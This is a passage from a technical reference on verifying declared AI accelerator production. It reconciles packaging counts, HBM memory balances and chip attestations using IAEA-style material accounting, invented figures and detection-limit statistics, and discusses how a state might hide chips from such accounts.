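Nvidia's Rubin is a useful example because the press has reported both of the other figures. TrendForce's *TSMC Advances Panel-Level Packaging, CoPoS Pilot Line Reportedly Set for June Completion* (2026) cites a Taiwanese newspaper report that a standard wafer fits only 7 packages of Rubin's size, and in some cases 4. TSMC says its yield for interposers of that size is consistently above 98%. So 10,000 wafers would give 10,000 × 7 × 0.98 = 68,600 accelerators.

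| Case, for 10,000 wafers | Packages per wafer | Yield | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, usual press figure | 7 | 98% | 68,600 |
| Rubin, no losses | 7 | 100% | 70,000 |
| Same size, troubled process | 7 | 65% | 45,500 |
| Rubin, if 9 fit | 9 | 98% | 88,200 |
| Larger package | 4 | 98% | 39,200 |

The press figure of 7 interposers per wafer may be too low for an upper limit. Chipmakers give interposer sizes as multiples of the reticle limit, the largest area a lithography machine can pattern in one exposure (26 by 33 mm). Rubin's interposer is 5.5 times that area, or about 4,700 square millimetres. If it were square, each side would be about 69 mm, and three rows of three would just fit on a 300 mm wafer. Real interposers needn't be square, and the plant may need extra space between them. But a verifier that assumed 7 when the plant could fit 9 would underestimate the plant's maximum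 output by more than a fifth. The verifier should ask for the wafer layout, or measure the interposer in a purchased accelerator and calculate how many could fit.

Yield matters less for packaging than for memory, at least once a process is mature. If the true yield is 98%, assuming no losses raises the upper limit by only 2%.

Packaging yields are harder to estimate for new designs. For Nvidia's B200, Epoch AI modelled yields from 65% to 95%. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up* mentions a design flaw that ruined yields until Nvidia reportedly redesigned part of the chip. A state with a young packaging industry could honestly report losses that large, or claim them falsely to explain where its memory went.

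Rejected packages can settle some of this because they are physical objects. Epoch AI assumes that nobody can recover the logic dies and HBM stacks from a failed package, so a genuine reject should still contain them. The invented state claimed to have lost 400,000 stacks during packaging, which means 50,000 failed packages at 8 stacks each. If the plant could present only 20,000, the other 240,000 stacks, enough for 30,000 accelerators, would need a different explanation.

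Suppose the invented state's packager reports that it assembled 1,060,000 packages and rejected 50,000. The upper limit is 1,060,000 until the verifier confirms the rejects, and 1,010,000 afterwards. The verifier would have to test a random sample of them, since a package with one faulty part may still work well enough to use. The plant would have to keep its rejects until the test, which it might not otherwise do.

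### When packages get larger

Packages are growing quickly. *TSMC Readies 8x Reticle Super Carrier Interposer For Next-Gen Chips* (Shilov, 2024) describes TSMC's largest interposers at the time as 3.3 times the reticle limit. By 2026, the largest were 5.5 times the limit. TrendForce cites a roadmap that reaches 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028, though TSMC itself recently gave 2029 as the date for the last step.

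Only four interposers of eight times the limit fit on a wafer. At 14 times the limit, a square interposer would be about 110 mm wide, and no more than three would fit. A plant could therefore process the same number of wafers each year while its accelerator count fell by more than half, even if the total computing power it shipped did not fall. According to some rumours, for example, Nvidia's next model, Rubin Ultra, would have four logic dies and 16 memory stacks in one package, although TrendForce passes on a report that foundries are still planning for two dies. To convert a plant's wafer count into accelerators, a verifier needs the count for each model.

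Manufacturers may also replace wafers with square panels, which waste less space at the edges. For the same eight-reticle interposer, TrendForce gives 4 units on a wafer, 9 on a 300 mm square panel and 36 on a panel of 510 by 515 mm. A verifier whose formula treated a large panel as a wafer would miss 32 of every 36 packages. TSMC's pilot line for panels was due to be complete in June 2026, and the industry expects volume production in 2028 or 2029.

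### How good are estimates from outside?

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity. Epoch AI uses industry reports to estimate it at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026. The 2026 range extends 10% either side of its midpoint. For a state that declared a million accelerators, a 10% error would be 100,000 accelerators.

Estimates of who uses the capacity vary in quality. Epoch AI and the bank JP Morgan estimate that Nvidia used 187,000 and 192,000 wafers respectively in 2024, a difference of less than 3%. Their estimates for Google's chips that year differ much more, at 51,000 and 70,000 wafers. Part of this gap may arise because JP Morgan lists the demand under Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, which also has other customers.

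Epoch AI finds that four American designers used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025. Its figures for Nvidia imply a total of about 644,000 wafers, which leaves about 84,000 not assigned to those four. Even at Rubin's 7 packages per wafer, these would be enough for more than half a million accelerators. Epoch AI warns against treating the remainder as spare capacity, because it also includes other designers' chips, inventory and errors in the model. Capacity figures alone would therefore give a very loose upper limit on production, so the verifier needs the plant's orders, invoices and reject records.

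### Why it matters who owns the packaging plant

If the invented state left the logic dies for 50,000 accelerators out of the fab's records and had its memory makers leave 400,000 stacks out of theirs, the fab's records and the memory balance would both agree with the declaration. But the dies and stacks would still have to go to a packaging plant, which would need 50,000 more substrates and payment for the work. If the packager is a separate firm, and especially if it is in another country, its books may show accelerators that appear in no other records.

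The packaging count adds little if one group controls design, fabrication and assembly, since the same people can remove the same accelerators from every set of records. TSMC both fabricates and packages most of the accelerators discussed above, so its fabrication and packaging counts are not really independent. TSMC's records would still be a good check on a foreign state's declaration, because the company has no obvious reason to help that state hide chips.

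It is not well established which firms package Chinese accelerators in 2026 or how many they can package. Epoch AI's packaging data do not cover Huawei or Cambricon. JCET and Tongfu work on stacking memory, but that doesn't show that they also join finished stacks to logic dies.

A verifier can roughly estimate how much packaging capacity to look for. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 750,000 accelerators with HBM in 2026. At 7 packages per wafer, this would require about 9,000 interposer wafers a month with a 98% yield, or nearly 14,000 with a 65% yield. The true number is probably lower, because the 950DT has only four memory stacks and should fit on a smaller interposer than Rubin's. Huawei could therefore need only about a tenth of TSMC's capacity, perhaps spread over several plants.

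The same lines can also package chips other than AI accelerators. At TSMC, AI chips use most of the CoWoS capacity, but networking chips and some other specialised processors use it too. Patel and colleagues noted in 2023 that lines for packaging phone processors could do some of the steps, including grinding, plating and placing dies. TSMC also reportedly plans to turn older fabs in Taiwan into packaging plants. If Chinese companies can repurpose lines and fabs in the same way, a verifier would have to look beyond the plants that a state lists as advanced packaging. It would also need to know what share of each plant's work went into accelerators, which is as unclear for Chinese plants as their capacity.

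### The American foundry due diligence rule

A rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, already requires some packaging firms to vouch for what is inside a package. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, connects the rule to the discovery that chips made by TSMC had reached Huawei. Chinese companies could use intermediaries to order chips and misstate their performance, and the fab had no easy way to check.

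Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reverses the burden of proof. When a fab or packaging firm wants to export a logic chip made with roughly 16-nanometre technology or better, BIS presumes that it is a controlled AI chip for data centres. The exporter can overcome this if the designer is one that BIS has approved or authorised. Otherwise, someone has to attest to the contents of the finished package. (These attestations are statements by companies and have nothing to do with the signed replies that chips send.)

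The fab can make the statement if it does the packaging itself outside China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. If another firm does the packaging, that firm must be on BIS's approved list. Either way, the statement must say the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. In 2026 this limit applies with or without HBM. For packages without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029.

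The fab estimates the number of transistors in a package by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies. At a hypothetical density of 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 200 square millimetres has 20 billion, which is below the threshold, but a package with two of these dies has 40 billion and exceeds it. BIS was worried that a customer would order dies below the threshold and have another company combine them.

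The rule also produces some production data, because fabs must report to BIS every quarter the product names and quantities they sold for each authorised designer. They don't have to report sales for approved designers, and BIS put Nvidia, AMD, Google's parent Alphabet and 30 others on the approved list from the start, so the reports leave out most of the world's accelerators. Their coverage was also due to shrink. After 13 April 2026, a designer could count as authorised only if it had applied for approval, and only for 180 days after applying. Any company that had applied by that date would have lost the status by 10 October.

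BIS issued these terms in January 2025 as an interim rule, invited comments and later corrected a licence requirement, so anyone relying on the rule in late 2026 should check the current regulations first.

Even with full compliance, the rule would not give a verifier a production total. It sorts products into those above and below a threshold, and a plant can truthfully state that a package has 29 billion transistors without disclosing how many it makes. CSIS also questions whether BIS has the capacity to enforce the rule.

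A treaty could require the same firms to report how many packages they complete for every designer, including approved designers. The firms already need to know which dies and how much memory go into each package, so the extra work might be small. These reports would help most with accelerators that a state sends abroad for packaging. No Chinese packaging firm was on the approved list when CSIS reviewed it, and TSMC had reportedly stopped shipping orders to packaging plants in China, even those run by approved firms. The reports would not cover accelerators that China both fabricates and packages at home.

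## Reconciling the counts and deciding when a difference matters

The verifier can now compare the invented state's declaration of 1,000,000 accelerators with several other counts. So far 920,000 accelerators have attested, and the packager reports that it assembled 1,060,000 packages and rejected 50,000 of them. Memory supply will add another figure. These numbers wouldn't match exactly even if the state were honest, because plants lose stacks, companies close their books on different days and clerks make mistakes. The verifier has to tell ordinary error from hidden production, and nuclear inspectors have worked on much the same problem since the 1970s.

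### How nuclear inspectors treat missing material

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that states aren't diverting uranium or plutonium from civilian plants to weapons. For each plant, or part of a plant, it compares the stock that the books imply with the stock that is physically there. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

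A plant that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg and ships 880 kg should have 120 kg left. If its staff find only 117 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg.

Someone may have stolen those 3 kg, they may be stuck inside the pipes, or the scales may have been slightly off. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, measurement error makes the balance differ from zero even in normal operation. Inspectors therefore estimate the standard error of the MUF, the typical size of the difference that measurement error alone would produce. A MUF of 3 kg would be unremarkable if the standard error were 2 kg, but alarming if it were 0.5 kg.

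The IAEA expects a standard error of 0.2% of the material at a uranium enrichment plant and 1% at a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel. The figure is 4% for separate stores of scrap and 25% for stores of waste.

Inspectors then choose a threshold above which they raise an alarm. The false-alarm probability is the chance of an alarm when nothing is missing. The detection probability is the chance of an alarm when a given amount is missing. A higher threshold reduces both, so combining very few false alarms with very sensitive detection requires better measurements. In its 2001 safeguards glossary, the IAEA put the usual false-alarm probability at 5% or less, and used detection probabilities of 90% where it wanted high assurance and 20% where low assurance was enough. The 2022 edition gives 1% as an example of a false-alarm probability and adds a medium detection level of 50%.

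These probabilities are of little use until someone decides how much missing material matters. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* lists four things the IAEA's advisers had to quantify: the significant quantity, the time allowed for detection, the risk of detection and the probability of a false alarm. For plutonium, the significant quantity is 8 kg, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb.

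A small percentage error at a large plant can be many times the significant quantity. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% standard error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* recounts a 1990 argument by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the IAEA couldn't meet its own detection goals at large plutonium plants, for technical and political reasons. A small percentage error in a count of a million accelerators can likewise be a significant number of chips.

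### What carries over to chips

Chips seem at first to be easier to account for than plutonium because they come in whole numbers. The IAEA distinguishes items, such as numbered fuel assemblies, from bulk material, such as powder and liquid. At a plant that handles only items, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. The IAEA applies its statistical test only to bulk material.

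Attesting accelerators are items in this sense, so no standard error can excuse a valid reply from an identity that isn't on the list.

The statistical test suits the memory count, even though HBM stacks can be counted individually. The maker may have a record of every stack, but an outside verifier sees invoices, warehouse totals and an estimated yield. The IAEA treats fuel pellets as bulk material when a plant has large numbers of them and doesn't identify each one, and the verifier is in much the same position with HBM stacks.

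Chip accounts differ from nuclear material accounts more in their errors than in their formulas. When the IAEA calculates a standard error, it includes the scatter and bias of measurements but excludes mistakes such as a wrongly copied figure. In a chip account, mistakes, missing paperwork and guesses about yield probably make up most of the error. The IAEA can also use a long record of operators and inspectors measuring the same material. The first chip verifier would have no such record, so its standard errors would rest on judgement for some years.

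Baker also identifies a disadvantage compared with nuclear verification. Centrifuges that enrich uranium to weapons grade scatter distinctive particles, which inspectors can detect from some distance, and AI has no obvious equivalent. But he notes that the supply chain for high-end chips is far more concentrated than the one for uranium, so a chip verifier has fewer companies to ask.

Accelerators have no agreed significant quantity. The draft treaty that would register clusters more powerful than 16 H100s sets that threshold for individual sites, and an account of a whole country's production can't come close to that precision.

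The balance covers only changes after it opens, so accelerators that the state already had need a separate count. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a "census" of existing chips, based on chipmakers' records and any government registries, and suggests that unaccounted-for computing power could probably fall to a level comparable with marginal sources such as consumer chips. That seems optimistic for a state whose chipmakers' records are in question.

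### Published comparisons

The closest published tally, in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), covers the whole world. It uses Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. The paper examines how much room this leaves for hidden facilities. A 22% gap would be far too wide for testing whether a declaration is true.

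Scher and colleagues also propose that national authorities check the clusters that owners declare against several years of sales records from chipmakers and distributors, including Huawei. They argue that even classified government programmes will probably have bought their chips through a traceable channel at some point. The check would work less well if the government and the chipmaker cooperated to hide a sale, and the proposal has no rule for how large a difference should cause concern.

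No published work seems to reconcile declared chip output with memory supply, packaging counts and chip attestations, so the arithmetic from here on is original to this reference, and all its inputs are invented.

### The memory account

| Step | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Opening stock of HBM stacks | 1,000,000 |
| Receipts, imported and domestic | +8,800,000 |
| Closing stock | −900,000 |
| Stacks used | 8,900,000 |
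| Stacks in packages that survived assembly, at 95% | 8,455,000 |
| Accelerators possible, at 8 stacks each | 1,056,875 |
| Accelerators declared | 1,000,000 |
| Difference | 56,875 |

The memory would have supplied about 57,000 more accelerators than the state declared. They would contain 455,000 stacks.

The earlier, simpler balance for the same state left only 100,000 stacks unexplained. Receipts haven't changed, but the verifier now also counts stacks held by distributors and stacks on packaging lines. Total inventory on this wider count fell by 100,000 stacks over the year, whereas on the narrower count it rose by 100,000. The verifier has also stopped subtracting 200,000 stacks that the state says went into other products, because no outsider has confirmed this. Those two changes add 400,000 unexplained stacks, and a slightly higher estimate of assembly losses removes 45,000.

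The figure of 1,057,000 is a best estimate, not a strict upper limit, since the same stacks would have supplied 1,112,500 accelerators if no package had failed. To judge whether the 57,000 difference matters, the verifier needs the standard error of the estimate.

### Combining the errors

Assume that the number of stacks used has a standard error of 2%. That is 178,000 stacks, or about a week's consumption, so a few late invoices and a warehouse miscount could easily produce it. Assume also that the 95% survival rate has a standard error of 2 percentage points. That is a relative error of 2.1%, slightly larger than the error on stacks.

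The verifier shouldn't simply add the two. If they are independent, an overestimate of one will often coincide with an underestimate of the other, and they will partly cancel. The usual rule is to square the relative errors, add the squares and take the square root:

√(2.0² + 2.1²) ≈ 2.9%

On 1,056,875 accelerators, this comes to about 30,700. The difference of 56,875 is then 56,875 ÷ 30,700 = 1.85 standard errors.

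A relative error of 2.9% is larger than the IAEA expects for any processing plant, but smaller than it expects for a scrap store. It may still be too low for a country with a young packaging industry. If both errors always went in the same direction, the combined error would be 4.1%, or about 43,000 accelerators, and the difference would be only 1.3 standard errors.

### Alarm or no alarm

The verifier is looking for surplus memory here, so it uses a one-sided test, which ignores shortfalls. If errors are normally distributed, a 5% false-alarm probability means a threshold of 1.645 standard errors, or about 50,500 accelerators. A 1% probability means 2.33 standard errors, or 71,400. The hypothetical difference of 57,000 would therefore raise an alarm at 5% but not at 1%.

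The acceptable false-alarm rate depends mostly on what an alarm leads to. At 5%, an honest state would face a false alarm about once in 20 yearly accounts. That is tolerable if an alarm leads to a letter asking for warehouse records, but even 1% may be too high if it leads to a public accusation or a demand to enter a military site. Negotiators could sensibly adopt both rates, with written questions when a discrepancy passes the 5% threshold and a formal challenge when it passes the 1% threshold. They would have to fix the thresholds before anyone saw the counts, because afterwards each side would know which threshold suited it.

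An honest state would show a surplus of at least 1.85 standard errors about 3% of the time, but such a surplus doesn't mean there is a 97% chance that the state cheated. That chance also depends on how common cheating is. Suppose one state in ten hides about 101,000 accelerators, and the verifier catches 95% of those cases but raises a false alarm for 5% of honest states. About two-thirds of all alarms would then be genuine. If only one state in a hundred hid that many, about one alarm in six would be genuine. The verifier can't determine from the counts which rate applies, so it also has to weigh other evidence about the state's intentions.

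### The smallest hidden production the account would reveal

The detection limit is the smallest number of undeclared accelerators that the account would reveal with a stated probability. For a 95% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the verifier can calculate it in two steps.

1. The alarm sounds at 1.645 standard errors, so an honest state triggers it only 5% of the time.
2. If the state hides some accelerators, the expected difference is no longer zero but the hidden number, and errors scatter the measured difference around it. For 95% of those results to exceed the threshold, the hidden number has to be another 1.645 standard errors above it.

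The total is 3.29 standard errors. One standard error is 30,700 accelerators, so the total is about 101,000 accelerators, or a tenth of the declared production. At the IAEA's high detection level of 90%, the limit would be about 90,000.

Smaller numbers are not invisible, but the state has a fair chance of getting away with them.

| Undeclared accelerators | Chance of an alarm at the 5% level | Chance at the 1% level |
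|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 2% |
| 30,000 | 25% | 9% |
| 50,000 | 49% | 24% |
| 100,000 | 95% | 82% |

A state that hid 10,000 accelerators would be only slightly more likely to trigger an alarm than an honest one. The IAEA describes a similar way of hiding material removed from nuclear plants, which it calls diversion into MUF (material unaccounted for). The diverter adjusts the accounts to reflect the removal, so the missing material appears as part of the MUF, and relies on the measurement error being large enough to mask it.

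These figures assume that the hidden accelerators have 8 memory stacks each, like the declared ones. With 4 each, the same amount of memory would supply twice as many accelerators, and the detection limit would be about 202,000. The figures also assume that errors are equally likely to make the estimate too high or too low, but an unrecorded delivery of smuggled memory always makes it too low. The 2% error covers only mistakes in existing records, so it doesn't account for these deliveries.

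Better records would reduce the limit, but improving only one of the two inputs helps less than one might hope.

| Error on stacks used | Error on survival | Combined error, accelerators | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 points | 30,700 | 101,000 |
| 2% | 0.5 points | 21,900 | 72,000 |
| 0.5% | 2 points | 22,900 | 75,000 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 points | 7,700 | 25,000 |

The survival rate is probably easier to improve, because the verifier can test a sample of the rejects. The IAEA's basic formula for a sample is

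*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*)),

where *N* is the number of items, *D* the number of false ones the verifier wants to be able to catch and *β* the accepted chance of missing them all. The packager claims 50,000 rejects. Half a percentage point of survival is about 5,300 packages. If that many of the rejects were really in working order, the verifier would need to test only 22 of them, picked at random, for a 90% chance of finding at least one. The formula assumes that the test never mistakes a working package for a dead one.

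### Compared with an AI cluster

Whether it is acceptable for 101,000 accelerators to go undetected depends on what someone could do with them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100s) need about 10 megawatts. At that rate, 101,000 accelerators, each as powerful as an H100, would need around 100 megawatts. The largest AI data centres operating in late 2026 draw several times as much, so the hidden accelerators wouldn't match the biggest clusters. But they would still make a very large cluster, enough for a great deal of training.

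A memory account this rough could therefore rule out a secret programme on the scale of the leading companies' largest sites, at least if the programme drew on only one year's production, but not a smaller programme that was still serious. An agreement meant to prevent any large undeclared training run would need the more precise records in the last row of the table above, and even 25,000 hidden accelerators might be too many.

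Satellites may cover part of the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. A single hidden site with all 101,000 accelerators should be visible, but the state could spread them over eleven sites that each stay under 10 megawatts.

### Five years of accounts

A state could also hide a modest number of chips every year. The IAEA adds up material unaccounted for (MUF) across successive balances, and a chip verifier can do the same with its own discrepancies, though how much it learns depends on where the errors come from.

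If each year's error is independent of the others, the errors partly cancel, and the total error grows with the square root of the number of years. After five years it is 30,700 × √5, or about 69,000 accelerators. If the same bias recurs every year, for example because the verifier always overestimates survival by the same amount, the errors add up to 5 × 30,700, or about 153,000.

| | One year | Five years, independent errors | Five years, same bias |
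|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 30,700 | 69,000 | 153,000 |
| Detection limit | 101,000 | 226,000 | 505,000 |
| Limit per year | 101,000 | 45,000 | 101,000 |

If the surplus of 57,000 appeared in all five years, it would total 284,000. That would be 4.1 standard errors if the errors were independent, and very unlikely to be due to chance. But if the same bias recurred every year, the total would still be 1.85 standard errors, as in the first year, and the verifier would have learned nothing from four more years of accounts. A constant bias and a constant rate of hidden production have the same effect on the totals, so the verifier can tell them apart only by checking the inputs, for instance by testing a new sample of rejects.

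Five yearly balances are surely too few to treat biases as random errors, as Sandia National Laboratories does over long enough periods. Errors in counting stock do become relatively less important over several years, though. One year's closing stock is the next year's opening stock, so a miscount of it raises one year's difference and lowers the next by the same amount. Over five years, only the first and last stock counts affect the total difference.

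Undeclared accelerators also keep running while a verifier waits for five years of data. The IAEA's 2001 goals allowed one month to detect a sudden loss of unirradiated material usable in weapons, and up to a year for less sensitive material. A chip verifier could balance its accounts every quarter, but mismatched closing dates would then cause a larger percentage error. The five-day mismatch in the earlier balance amounts to about 13,000 accelerators whether the period is a quarter or a year, which is 1.2% of a year's production but nearly 5% of a quarter's.

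### Comparing memory with packages

The packager's report allows a second test that doesn't depend on the survival rate. The packager reported assembling 1,060,000 packages, which would have taken 8,480,000 stacks, but the memory account shows that plants used 8,900,000. That leaves 420,000 stacks unaccounted for between the memory makers and the packager. The IAEA calls this kind of gap a shipper/receiver difference, and inspectors test it separately from the MUF.

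The standard error on stacks used is 178,000. If the packager's count is nearly exact, the gap is 2.4 standard errors, which is enough to raise an alarm even at the 1% level. Comparing the same memory figure with the declaration gave a doubtful result, but this result is clearer because the comparison has one fewer source of error.

The two surpluses should not count as independent confirmation of each other, because both tests use the estimate of 8,900,000 stacks. If that estimate is too high, both surpluses are too large. Running more tests also increases the chance of a false alarm. A verifier who ran two independent tests, each at the 5% level, would raise at least one false alarm against an honest state almost 10% of the time.

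The package count also limits how many accelerators the state can have left out of its declaration. Once the verifier has confirmed the rejects, the upper limit from packages is 1,010,000 accelerators. If the packager's report is honest and no other plant did the same work, the state can have hidden at most 10,000 accelerators (60,000 if the rejects turn out to be fictitious), and the missing stacks would be in storage or in another product. If there is a plant that the state didn't list, the stacks may be in accelerators.

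### Reading a mismatch

The table lists what each kind of mismatch might mean. Most mismatches have several innocent explanations, so the verifier should first ask the question that best separates these from the suspicious ones.

| Pattern | Innocent causes | Suspicious causes | Next question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent declared chips | Storage, early failures, models that can't attest | Diversion to a secret site; list entries with no chip behind them | Can a random sample of the silent chips answer a new challenge? |
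| Unlisted identities | Clerical errors, imported chips, production from another period | A production lot left out of the declaration | Which lot did the dies come from, and where are the other chips from it? |
| Excess memory | Uncounted stock, high assembly losses, other products, different closing dates | Undeclared accelerators; packaging at an unlisted plant | Who received the extra stacks, and can they show them? |
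| Excess packages | Packages waiting for final test, unrecorded rejects, products outside the agreement | Working accelerators left off the list | Does each extra package have a listed identity or a confirmed fault? |
| Too little memory or too few packages | A missed supplier, accelerators with fewer stacks | An inflated declaration; smuggled memory | How many stacks do sample accelerators contain, and who supplied them? |

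The verifier shouldn't subtract one pattern from another. The invented state has 30,000 silent chips that it can't explain and a memory surplus equal to 57,000 accelerators. The silent chips are on the list, so the declaration already covers their memory. The 57,000 would therefore be in addition to the 30,000, and it would be wrong to report only the difference of 27,000.

Some combinations of discrepancies narrow the possible explanations. A surplus of both memory and packages is more worrying than either alone, because the state had the parts for extra accelerators and a plant that assembled something. A surplus of packages without extra memory could mean accelerators that use ordinary memory instead of HBM. Unlisted identities with a memory surplus probably deserve the fastest response, since the identities show that some undeclared chips exist and the memory surplus suggests how many.

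Other proposed checks can answer some of the questions in the table. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart) lists power accounting, which compares a data centre's actual power draw with the draw expected from its declared chips. A higher draw could reveal some of the missing accelerators inside a declared site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking the location and owner of random samples of chips from manufacture until destruction. If chips are not attesting, the verifier could trace them from their last confirmed owner.

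The state may lie in its answers, but asking is still worthwhile because a specific lie gives the verifier something to check. Baker mentions that Syria once told the IAEA that some suspect material was for radiation shielding in hospitals, while the shipping papers listed its purpose as acid filtration.

### Which explanations to accept

Unverified explanations can make almost any difference disappear. If the invented state claimed that only 90% of packages had survived, rather than the 95% the verifier assumed, the memory would have been enough for 1,001,250 accelerators and the surplus would almost vanish. The state could get the same result by claiming 479,000 more stacks in its closing stock. The IAEA calls such entries "MUF tuners". Its examples include waste, discards and later corrections to the accounts, which a plant operator could use to set the MUF to any figure.

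The state should therefore declare its losses, stocks and other uses on the day it commits to its list of accelerators, before it knows how large a gap it would have to explain. It can correct the figures later, but each correction should come with evidence that the verifier can test. The verifier should look especially closely at any correction that matches the size of the surplus.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Statistical evaluation of material unaccounted for* (1974) describes a rule that required certain companies to report any MUF that exceeded both its statistical limit and a specified quantity. They also had to give the probable reasons and say what they were doing about it. Requiring both conditions before demanding an explanation would suit chips as well. As the accounts improve, even a difference of 2,000 accelerators might become statistically significant, and the parties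 may not want a diplomatic dispute over it.

When differences remain, the IAEA distinguishes discrepancies from anomalies. A discrepancy is an inconsistency in the records. It becomes a possible anomaly, which is more serious, if it involves at least one significant quantity. Refusing or restricting an inspector's access is also a possible anomaly. A chip agreement would need its own significant quantity to use this distinction, and should set it with the detection limit in mind. If the parties chose 10,000 accelerators but the accounting could reliably detect only violations of 101,000 or more, most violations involving 10,000 would not trigger an alarm.

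In the invented case, the verifier should first ask about the 200,000 stacks that supposedly went into other products. If foreign buyers confirm that they received them, the memory surplus falls from 57,000 accelerators to about 33,000, or 1.1 standard errors. The gap between the memory makers' and the packager's counts falls to 1.2 standard errors. Both alarms then clear, although the state could still have hidden 33,000 accelerators. If no buyer can show the stacks, both alarms stand, and the verifier should next ask which other plants in the country could have packaged them.

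## How undeclared production can escape the accounts

A gap between two counts gives the verifier something to investigate. It is harder to know what to do when the memory, the packages and the declaration all agree, because a careful cheat would aim for the same result an honest state would produce. A dishonest state can reach that result in four main ways: a production line can be missing from every record, one authority can write all the records, the state can exaggerate its losses, or it can use stocks built up before its first declaration.

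### A production line missing from every record

If the invented state runs a second chain of plants that makes its own dies, memory and packages, and declares none of them, the declared plants' books could be completely accurate and every balance would close. The detection limit of about 101,000 accelerators doesn't apply, because it reflects errors in the records the verifier has. The counts would agree equally well whether the second chain made 20,000 accelerators or 500,000.

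A complete hidden supply chain is hard to build because an advanced fab needs machines that only a few companies can make. A single undeclared plant seems more plausible. A declared fab could process extra wafers, and an undeclared plant could supply the memory for the resulting chips. Huawei, for instance, hasn't said who makes its own-brand memory.

### One authority behind every record

A state can also hide accelerators made in its declared plants if it controls what those plants report. The packaging count could expose 50,000 accelerators missing from the fab's and memory makers' books, but only if the packager were independent. In the table, the invented state's industry ministry controls all three and tells them to leave out the same 50,000 accelerators and their 400,000 memory stacks. For simplicity, the example assumes that inventories stay the same all year and none of the hidden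 packages fail.

| Invented account | True figure | Declared figure |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies put into packages | 2,200,000 | 2,100,000 |
| HBM stacks imported | 2,800,000 | 2,800,000 |
| HBM stacks made at home | 6,000,000 | 5,600,000 |
| HBM stacks used | 8,800,000 | 8,400,000 |
| Packages assembled | 1,100,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Packages rejected | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Accelerators | 1,050,000 | 1,000,000 |

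A verifier who saw only the declared figures would find nothing wrong. The 8,400,000 memory stacks fill 1,050,000 packages at 8 per package. The declared dies fill the same number of packages, and subtracting the rejects leaves exactly 1,000,000 accelerators. Attestation doesn't reveal the 50,000 hidden accelerators either, because they never respond to attestation requests.

Checking the import figure with foreign suppliers would not expose the scheme, because that figure is true. Imports make up only about a third of the stacks, and the ministry took all 400,000 missing stacks out of the domestic figure. But if the packager bought every substrate from one foreign company, the scheme would fail, because that company's invoices would be a complete record that the ministry could not edit. They would show 1,100,000 substrates for a declared 1,050,000 packages.

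### When a second count adds assurance

The reason is a simple piece of probability. For two counts, A and B,

chance that both miss the hidden chips = chance that A misses them × chance that B misses them, given that A did.

Suppose counts A and B each have a 50% chance of missing 50,000 hidden accelerators, roughly the memory account's miss rate at the 5% alarm level. If the counts are independent, both miss in 25% of cases. If B misses 80% of the time when A does, both miss in 40% of cases. If B always misses when A does, both miss in 50% of cases, and the second count adds no chance of detection. The ministry's scheme is worse still because it ensures that both counts miss.

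A count adds assurance only to the extent that its source is independent of the others. To judge this, the verifier can ask whether the person who removed an accelerator from one record could also remove it from the next without outside help. Records from separate companies are not independent if one ministry can give orders to both. A foreign supplier's records usually are, unless the supplier broke export rules and has its own sales to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* applies similar reasoning to AI development and deployment, proposing six largely independent layers of checks, each meant to be able to verify compliance alone.

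### Overstated losses and earlier stocks

Exaggerating losses requires fewer people to take part, because only those at final test would have to lie. The hypothetical state could report its dies, stacks and 1,100,000 packages truthfully, then claim 100,000 rejects instead of 50,000. If the verifier asked to see the rejects, the state could say it had already crushed them.

Undeclared stocks from before the agreement are harder to catch because the state can use them without creating a discrepancy in the accounts. Suppose it has 900,000 memory stacks on the opening day and declares 500,000. During the year it puts the other 400,000 into hidden accelerators. By the closing day the warehouse stock matches the accounts, so even an honest stocktake would find nothing.

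A state would have plenty of time to prepare, since treaty negotiations would probably give it more notice than the four weeks in which Samsung reportedly rushed HBM to China before the American deadline. The verifier should therefore ask suppliers for sales records covering the several years before the opening date. Accelerators finished before that date fall outside the production declaration and need the separate census discussed earlier.

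### Growth medium in Iraq

The best-documented test of this kind of accounting comes from the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council set up in 1991 to verify that Iraq had given up its biological and chemical weapons and its long-range missiles. Iraq denied ever having made biological weapons, but it had imported large amounts of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. It said the medium was for hospitals.

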